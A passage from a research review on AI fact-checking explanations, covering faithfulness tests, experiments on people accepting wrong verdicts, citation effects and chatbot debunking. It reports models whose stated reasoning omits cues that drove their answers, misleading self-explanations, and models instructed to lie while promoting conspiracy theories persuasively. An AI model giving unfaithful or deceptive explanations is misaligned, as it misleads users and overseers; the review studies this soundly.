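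Free-text explanations need other tests, since their words may not appear in the input. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, insert a word into the input and look for cases where the answer changes. In one example, the input described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and a model had to decide whether this implied that the man was outdoors. The model assigned a 99.8% probability to the text leaving this open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to the man being outdoors. Its new explanation, that he was sweeping the ground, was plausible but did not mention "greyish", the word that had changed the answer. The sweeping was in both versions of the text.

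A model could pass this test simply by repeating its whole input every time, because it would then mention every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore prefer to record, for each inserted word, whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word, and then correlate the two. A model that mentions 40% of inserted words regardless of their effect scores zero. Across 75 models, the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on all the measures.

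To test whether a model's step-by-step reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises studies in which models, including recent ones built to reason at length, followed such cues but left them out of their reasoning. Sun notes that researchers dispute what this means, since later work suggests that the written reasoning may be incomplete rather than false. The difference may not matter much to a user of a fact-checker, because the display omits the cue's influence either way.

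Another way to test an explanation is to edit it. The method in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has the model rewrite its explanation, with as few changes as possible, to support a different answer, and then answer again given the new text. If the answer changes to match, the original counts as faithful. This shows that explanations affect the model's answers, but not that the original explanation reported how the model first reached its answer. Devasier found a strong effect of this kind in LLaDA-8B, which was right on 57.3% of claims when given the flawed justifications from the forced verdicts and on 97.1% when given justifications written by human annotators. Yet when the model worked freely, it normally settled on a verdict in the first few steps, before the justification was complete, so it may not have needed the justification to reach that verdict.

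The most encouraging results come from a test of whether explanations help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

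(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 30%, because it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

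Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among commercial models, in contrast to the trend Siegel and colleagues reported. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. None of their datasets involved fact-checking, where explanations can draw on documents, so the rates there could be quite different.

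These tests don't all measure the same property. Sun trained three medium-sized models to do better on one test of step-by-step reasoning at a time, then gave them the other tests. The improvements often didn't carry over. A company that advertises faithful explanations should therefore state which test they passed. Sun also compared two versions of a system that explains its uncertainty, and people rated the version that scored higher for faithfulness as less helpful.

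### What fact-checkers ask for, and what other readers need

Professional fact-checkers worry less about faithfulness than this research might suggest. *Show Me the Work* is based on interviews with ten of them, from five continents, in June and July 2024. Nine talked about being able to repeat a check and nine about being able to verify it, while only three raised faithfulness. They wanted a tool to list the sources and search terms it had used and the passages that decided the verdict, preferably from primary sources such as court records or official data. An American trainer gave the example of a tool reporting that it had searched someone's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by keyword. Seven also wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data, since tools often failed on languages and accents that the data did not cover.

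Human fact-checkers also wanted the explanation to suit the verdict. When a claim is false, they explain how they know and where the claim came from. When it is misleading, they supply the missing context. When it is unproven, some lay out the available evidence and leave readers to decide. Most automated systems give the same kind of explanation for every verdict.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to be faithful to how the tool reached its verdict. Three would accept a clear explanation they could pass on to readers even if it did not match the tool's inner workings. The American trainer worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Fact-checkers' own articles are not faithful records either. Several interviewees struggled to say how they reach a verdict and mentioned instinct, and they acknowledged that their articles make often chaotic research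 look orderly. Readers can trust these articles because they can follow the links and reach the same conclusion. An automated explanation can also let readers check a single claim this way without being faithful. Faithfulness matters more for judging the tool's verdict on the next claim, because users who don't know how it reached the last one can't tell when it is likely to fail.

Few members of the public will repeat a check on a post they are scrolling past. The interviewees assume their readers have little background knowledge, and they know that some will remember only the word "true" or "false". Short, plain explanations probably serve such readers better than a search log, though the log should be available to anyone who wants it. Professionals may gain less from fluent prose. *Show Me the Work* cites an experiment in which free-text explanations helped lay people identify false information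 but did not help journalists.

Lay readers also differ from one another. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites one explanation to suit different people. It starts from four styles: a direct answer with minimal support, an account organised around the evidence, one that spells out the reasoning, and one in plain language. For the windmill claim, the direct version might be "False. On a good site, a turbine can repay its energy cost within three years." A language model simulated the readers and chose the version each would prefer, so the results don't show what real people want. The system also checks that each version keeps the verdict and stays within the evidence. This protects readers from invented facts, but it doesn't test whether the reasons given are the ones that produced the verdict. Training on readers' preferences also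 rewards explanations that sound plausible.

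## Why wrong verdicts are believed when they come with explanations

Language models can write a fluent case for a wrong verdict as well as for a right one, so an explanation can do harm whenever the system makes a mistake. Most of the researchers who have looked for this harm have found it. (Warren and colleagues, whose experiment the next section discusses, are an exception.)

### ChatGPT against ten paragraphs of Wikipedia

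*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to systematically compare a chatbot's explanations with the search results a person would otherwise read. The researchers recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used facts from Wikipedia to try to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

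The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, almost 1,900 words per claim. A third read a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from the same ten paragraphs.

People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. Those with the paragraphs reached 73% and those with the explanations 74%, a negligible difference. But people with the explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for those with the paragraphs, so on these averages the explanations look clearly better.

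ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the results look very different when the other 22% are considered separately. The table also includes the two remaining groups, which saw displays meant to reduce overreliance.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
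| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation accepted the wrong verdict 65% of the time, so they were right only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drop from 87% to 35% is due to the claims, since even people who saw no explanation found the claims that ChatGPT got wrong harder. A fairer comparison is within the last column, where people with an explanation did worse than people with no help. Each figure in that column is based on about 70 judgements from 16 people, so the exact values are uncertain.

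The explanation group scored 74%, which was also lower than the 78% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They rejected some wrong verdicts, but they rejected more right ones.

Si and colleagues asked participants to give reasons for their decisions. Those who accepted wrong verdicts often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who caught an error had most often (41% of cases) noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York.

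When people rejected a correct verdict, the most common reason was personal knowledge or a guess (46%). One participant who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered hearing the false claim that well-behaved inmates could earn time in a music room.

### Two attempts at a repair

A contrastive explanation gives the case for a claim and the case against it side by side. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write both and showed them to users without an overall verdict. Users' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. Since ChatGPT was usually right, the loss outweighed the gain. Based on these averages, contrastive explanations gave an overall accuracy of about 69% and would have beaten ordinary ones only if ChatGPT had been right less than 60% of the time.

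This display can mislead users because a model can produce a persuasive case for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in wins among managers in major league history. The case against it gave his true rank, fifth, but some participants believed the case for it, which only repeated that he ranks third and attributed this to Wikipedia. The case against the Neptune claim was easier to dismiss because it counted proposed missions as visits and treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13".

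The most common reason participants gave for choosing a side was that its argument was stronger (42% of reasons). In another 27% of cases, ChatGPT was supposed to argue for opposite answers but both texts supported the same one, and participants chose that answer. A more capable model would probably leave fewer such clues, since it could argue competently for either side. Contrastive explanations might therefore work less well now than in 2023, though they might also present better evidence for the correct side.

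The other fix was to show the ten paragraphs together with the explanation, which now cited them. Accuracy stayed at 87% when ChatGPT was right and was 43% when it was wrong. Si and colleagues found no significant advantage over either the explanation or the paragraphs alone, and concluded that the combination was probably redundant. That conclusion may be too harsh, because overall accuracy works out at about 77%, the highest of the five groups, and with only 16 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

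When ChatGPT was wrong, though, people who saw both its explanation and the paragraphs of evidence judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. They seem to have read the evidence, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the paragraphs alone. An explanation may sway readers even when the evidence against it is on the same screen.

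### Explanations written to be wrong

Si and colleagues could study only the mistakes ChatGPT made, which tended to be on harder claims. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, avoided this problem by producing a right and a wrong explanation for each headline. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences beginning "This is true because" and "This is false because", and kept the versions that a program ranked highest and passed their own checks. They call the wrong explanations deceptive, but readers would see much the same text if a fact-checking system had made a mistake.

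The 589 American participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's feedback, half of which was wrong, and could change their ratings. About half the participants saw only a verdict, and the others also saw an explanation.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total change in belief.

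Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than right ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that wrong explanations may be more novel or emotional, as fake news often is. The difference may also come from the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it, so if most people's initial ratings were mostly correct, wrong explanations had more room to change them. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. The evidence that wrong explanations persuade more than right ones is therefore weaker than the evidence that explanations strengthen wrong verdicts.

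Readers noticed some bad reasoning. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. Among wrong explanations, invalid ones raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones. For true headlines, validity made no reliable difference. Checking the logic catches only one kind of error, because a verdict can follow logically from a made-up fact.

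People who scored well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, were no less likely than others to be misled by wrong explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full results for how well people thought they knew each topic. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a wrong explanation of it, and the researchers suspect this was due to overconfidence.

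That version also covers a second experiment with trivia, and one of its examples shows how hard it is to prepare such material. The statement that a plane's black box is black is labeled true, and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange is labeled deceptive, although they are in fact orange. The results for headlines above don't depend on the trivia items, but the researchers had checked the headlines by the same procedure.

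### Lay readers and journalists

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested whether people who check facts for a living resist wrong verdicts better than others. They recruited 406 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 27 journalists. Each participant judged eight news articles before and after seeing a truthfulness rating they believed came from an AI system. The rating was right for six articles, but it labelled one true article as fake and one fake article as true.

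Some participants saw only the rating. Others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a short prose explanation. Human experts prepared all of these, partly from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, so the experiment tested what an ideal system might produce.

The AI's ratings raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, but the journalists' only from 88% to 89%. The crowdworkers gained most from the prose explanations, which brought them close to the journalists' level. They were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 75%, whereas Si and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the system helping them. One likely reason is that Schmitt and colleagues chose a clearly true and a clearly fake article for the two wrong ratings, to make the errors easier to spot.

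Even so, both groups did worse on those two articles after seeing the rating than before. The crowdworkers followed the wrong ratings more than the journalists did, and Schmitt and colleagues report that the prose explanations encouraged this "blind trust". So the explanations that helped lay readers most also made them most likely to accept a wrong rating.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about experts because it split 27 journalists among three displays and included only two wrong ratings. Journalists who scored higher on a media literacy questionnaire lost less accuracy on the wrongly rated articles, but crowdworkers' accuracy fell on those articles whatever their score. The questionnaire asked people to rate their own skills, such as identifying misinformation, and a high score may be a better indicator of skill among people who do this professionally.

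*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the same experiment, concludes that the explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve people's accuracy. Among participants who saw only the rating, 20% asked for more information about how the AI had arrived at it, compared with 8% of those who had a prose explanation. People evidently want explanations and ask fewer questions once they have one, which may be part of why they believe wrong verdicts.

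### Checking an AI's answers against an article

The experiments so far used old models, small groups or few errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent one at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from popular articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place, which technology it used and what it found. The right answer was always in the article, which makes this task simpler than checking a news claim against the open web.

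The study had 162 participants, all in the United States, in three groups of 54. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, as ranked by a standard search method that compares words. The third saw an explanation by a language model and could not open the article. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average.

The model the researchers used, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had answered all 15 questions correctly, so they told it to write plausible but wrong answers. One wrong answer, for an article about the capercaillie (a large grouse) in Scotland, placed the study in Alberta, Canada.

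| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate, and the differences were not statistically significant. But only 70% of the answers were right, so people who accepted 86.5% of them must have accepted many wrong ones. The table contains enough information to work out how many. Let R be the share of all answers that people accepted and A their accuracy. As in the accuracy formula in the first section, a is the rate at which they accepted right answers and b the rate at which they accepted wrong ones. Then

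R = 0.7a + 0.3b

A = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

b = (R − A + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, b is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60, so they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and caught 40%. By the same calculation, people given the three paragraphs caught 81% of the errors and people given the full article caught 74%. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly on the wrong answers and found that the explanation group did significantly worse than both of the others.

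The groups had similar accuracy because they made different mistakes. The explanation group accepted about 98% of the right answers, compared with 91% for the group given the full article and 84% for the group given only three paragraphs. People in the last group seem to have rejected an answer when they couldn't find support for it, even if the support was elsewhere in the article. All three groups rated their confidence at just over 4 out of 5, so people who missed most of the errors were as confident as people who caught most of them.

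Two details of the experiment could have affected the 40% figure. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, but it explained why some of the wrong answers were incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants presumably caught more errors than they would have if every explanation had supported its answer. On the other hand, the instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. This made the explanation sound like an independent second opinion, which may have led people to accept more answers than they would if a system were justifying its own verdict.

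The explanations did more harm when the answers were complicated. For short answers such as a location, the display did not significantly affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people shown an explanation accepted more answers than the other groups and were less accurate than people shown the full article. Irons and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, but many claims that people want checked are more like summaries than place names.

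### How accurate the system has to be

An explanation makes people accept more right verdicts and more wrong ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the system is right. Call the explanation display 1 and the paragraphs display 2. The two give equal accuracy when the share of right verdicts is

p* = (b₁ − b₂) / [(b₁ − b₂) + (a₁ − a₂)]

b₁ − b₂ is the extra share of wrong verdicts that people accept because of the explanation, and a₁ − a₂ is the extra share of right ones. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, these are about 0.40 and 0.14, so explanations give higher accuracy than the paragraphs only if the system is right more than about 74% of the time (the break-even point, p*). When explanations are compared with the full article, the break-even point is about 82%. The results of Si and colleagues, from a different task and an older model, give a break-even point of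 about 70% between explanations and paragraphs.

These are calculations from published averages, and neither team reports them. They also assume that people's acceptance rates stay the same as the system improves, which may not be true. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, and a better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Readers of the paragraphs might also learn to reject fewer right answers. The real break-even point could therefore be higher or lower.

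A good current system probably exceeds the 74% break-even point on many kinds of claim. Even GPT-4o came close to it on the AVeriTeC benchmark when it had web articles to work from. But the break-even point applies to each kind of claim separately, so a system's average accuracy can be misleading. If a checker correctly judges 95% of familiar myths and 60% of breaking news claims, then on these figures its explanations would help readers with the myths and harm them with the news, though they might look equally good in both cases.

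The calculation also treats accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts and 950 are right. At the rates implied by the experiment, readers of explanations would accept 30 wrong verdicts and reject 18 right ones, while readers of paragraphs would accept 10 wrong verdicts and reject about 150 right ones. Explanations therefore lead to far fewer mistakes in total, but to three times as many accepted wrong verdicts. Paragraphs would be better only if accepting a wrong verdict did at least six to seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is hard to imagine for a question about Neptune's moons, but it may well be true for one about drug doses.

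### Why people accept wrong explanations

Fluency is the most familiar suspected cause. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think that a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to assess claims about climate change. Answers that were more positive in tone and richer in meaning tended to get higher credibility ratings, but differences between participants, such as age and views on climate science, mattered more.

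Fluency can partly explain why wrong explanations are about as persuasive as right ones, since a model writes both in the same style. But readers also respond to content. Danry and colleagues found no differences between their right and wrong explanations in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, yet people were less persuaded by the illogical ones. The participants who noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself were reading equally fluent prose.

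People may also believe wrong verdicts to save effort. In both experiments that compared explanations with evidence, people given explanations took the least time, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people accept complicated answers partly to avoid the work of checking them. But saving effort doesn't explain the results of Si and colleagues, whose participants spent 2.7 minutes per claim when given both the evidence paragraphs and the explanation, and still accepted more than half of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts.

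Irons and colleagues prefer an account from research on automation in other fields. People usually perform better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they become less engaged and miss more of its errors. Retrieved paragraphs only provide information, whereas an explanation with a verdict also gives the reader a conclusion. Results for contrastive explanations fit this account too, because people judged claims that were difficult for ChatGPT much better when it gave arguments for both sides and left the decision to them.

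A bare verdict did about 70% of the damage in Danry and colleagues' experiment, which also supports this account, though the other 30% shows that the reasons matter as well. Reasons may work partly by making the decision look as if somebody has already checked it. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, all three groups saw the AI's answer, so the explanation endorsing it must have caused the extra acceptance. Participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, even though they had been told that a different AI wrote the explanations.

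Lack of knowledge probably makes people more likely to believe a wrong verdict that comes with an explanation. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment mentioned their own lack of knowledge, and the journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong ratings better than the crowdworkers did. But feeling knowledgeable did not protect participants in Danry and colleagues' experiment, and it led to many of the rejections of right verdicts in Si and colleagues' experiment.

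Of these causes, giving readers a ready-made decision is the best supported, and it does the most harm to those who have nothing to compare the decision with. Readers who don't know the subject and can't see the evidence can only check whether the explanation makes sense. This check caught errors fairly often with GPT-3.5, whose explanations sometimes contradicted its verdicts. Stronger models presumably produce fewer such contradictions, so the check may catch a smaller share of their errors.

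### The same persuasion when the system is right

An explanation's ability to persuade also makes it useful when the verdict is right. The best-known evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against that evidence in a short conversation. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average. The effect was still present two months later, and it occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

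Costello and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs failed because they were too general. A believer may have a specific detail in mind that a standard rebuttal doesn't mention, but a chatbot can respond to it. Many psychologists had thought that these beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal has since issued an expression of concern about the paper, after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied the participant screening rules inconsistently. They corrected the public dataset, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of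 2,190. The reduction of about 20% still holds and persists after two months.

Later experiments have found similar effects. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success with some of the oldest conspiracy theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes work showing that chatbots can also counter new ones while they are still spreading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports one such test, conducted within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024.

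The closest comparison with a fact-check label comes from Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election. People lost more confidence in their own claim when an AI fact-checked it in conversation than when they were just told it was incorrect. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked no better than tailoring it to the facts they had cited. When the verdict is right, a detailed case against a false belief can weaken it much more than a label can.

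The content of the argument seems to matter more than who delivers it. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways and found that most changes made little difference. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment in which the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

These results depend on the AI having been right. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker checked claims GPT-4 Turbo had made in the original conversations and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false. That accuracy is far above any of the break-even points calculated earlier. Most of the conspiracy theories were also well known, and automated checkers do best with familiar claims.

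*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Several leading models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who had talked to a model that promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who had talked to one that debunked it.

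Debunking did, however, produce more of the very large changes in belief than promoting a conspiracy theory. It also improved the social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, whereas promoting the theory had little effect on their posts. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting one.

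That last remedy, telling the model to be accurate, is less promising for a fact-checker whose mistakes are unintended. It works when the model's training or sources contain the right answer. If the evidence is missing or misleading, the checker can follow the instruction and still produce a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict.

Corrections may be more useful, since Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. But the researchers knew which conversations had been misleading and could reach every participant. The operators of a public fact-checker would first have to discover the mistake and then find the people who had read it.

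## Showing the evidence and its sources

An explanation can make sense and still be false, so readers need to see the evidence to check it. Many chatbots now provide some evidence, but they differ in how much work they leave to the reader.

### From a bare link to a full document

A list of web addresses under the answer takes up little space, but readers have to leave the page and search for the relevant sentence, possibly in a long document. A numbered citation at least shows readers which statement a source is supposed to support. A quoted passage saves them the search, but software usually chooses the passage and may leave out important context or even the evidence for a correct answer, as seems to have happened in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Showing the whole document in the same window keeps the context but gives people more to read.

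All four forms can also influence people who don't read the evidence, because an answer with sources looks better researched than one without. Sources could therefore help careful readers catch errors but make the same errors more believable to everyone else.

### Links that few people open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked a source, they avoided the error seven times and accepted it four times. But ChatGPT often gave no sources unless participants asked for them, and few asked at first.

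The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three web links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant pages, which were mostly accurate as far as the researchers could check.

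| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Many of the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

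Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in earlier experiments. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, whether or not there was an explanation. On these averages, adding links improves people's accuracy no matter how often the system is right. By the break-even formula in the previous section, adding an explanation to the links improves accuracy only if the system is right more than about 57% of the time.

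Participants opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, participants found the right answer only 37.0% of the time even if they had opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't open them and 19.5% if there were no links. People who click may be more careful in general, so reading the source may not explain all of the difference.

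The second figure is harder to explain, since an unopened link shows only its address. Warren and colleagues suggest that the links may have helped more because the linked sites were credible than because of what they contained. But a link to a reputable site should also make a wrong answer more credible, and agreement with wrong answers fell. Kim and colleagues think the links may have encouraged slower, more careful thought. The gap between unopened links and no links is under five points, so it could also be due to chance.

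Links also made people more confident. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and lowered the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Yet only 32% of participants in that condition ended up with the right answer.

### Citations that support nothing

Kim and colleagues tested good sources, but warn that poor sources or broken links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Other researchers have tested more directly whether they do.

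In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one, or five, shown as numbers in brackets. The cited web pages were relevant for some participants, and for others were picked at random from the citations for other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

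Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their regression supports this only weakly. Trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. This leaves random citations 0.13 points ahead of none, well within the margin of error.

The penalty is puzzling because participants could see a citation's address only by moving the mouse over its number, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the rest, they could not know that the citations were random. Chance differences between groups of roughly 100 people may therefore explain much of the penalty and part of the gain from citations. When participants did check random citations, the answers scored 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations. Finding an irrelevant citation did not noticeably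 lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions about public affairs, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. References raised trust and willingness to share the answer. Valid references raised them no more than broken or invented ones did, an effect Li and Aral call a "veneer of rigor".

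The effect was larger among people without a college degree and varied by subject. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may already have firmer views on some of those subjects, though Li and Aral did not test this. They measured trust, not reliance, so their results don't show how many people would accept a wrong answer because of a false reference.

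People are also largely indifferent to the quality of citations when they choose between answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes by users who compared answers from AI systems that can search the web, and estimates how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with winning. Citations that supported the text had a coefficient of 0.29, irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, and those that contradicted the text had no significant effect. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), neither the quality ratings of the cited news outlets nor their political leaning had a significant effect on users' preferences.

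Researchers judging answers to scientific questions are more discriminating. According to *SciArena* (2025), a platform where they compare answers and vote, they clearly prefer citations that are relevant and attached to the right statement. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that judges favoured answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The effects were modest: two to four percentage points for a typical difference between answers. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, judges with doctoral training also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

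The difference could come from expertise, or from the task, since people who agree to evaluate scientific answers probably look more closely than people who just want an answer. It affects more than individual readers because companies use preferences like these to train their models. Training on ordinary users' votes could reward a model almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a relevant one.

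### Documents one click away

Few people follow links, but many are impressed by them anyway. Warren and colleagues' windmill experiment tested a display that makes checking easier by putting the system's two documents a click away on the same page. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims.

The experiment divided participants into three groups. One group read an explanation of the verdict, and a second read an explanation of what had made the system more or less certain. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score. Every participant saw four right and four wrong verdicts, some with high certainty and some with low. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

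| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Participants who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions based at least partly on the evidence, by participants' own account | 71% | 65% | 68% |

Overall, people accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. But people accepted verdicts more often when the certainty score was high (63%) than when it was low (47%).

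Participants read far more of the evidence than those in the experiments with links. Across the three groups, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened a document. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, the explanation for 52%, the verdict for 41% and their own knowledge for 20%.

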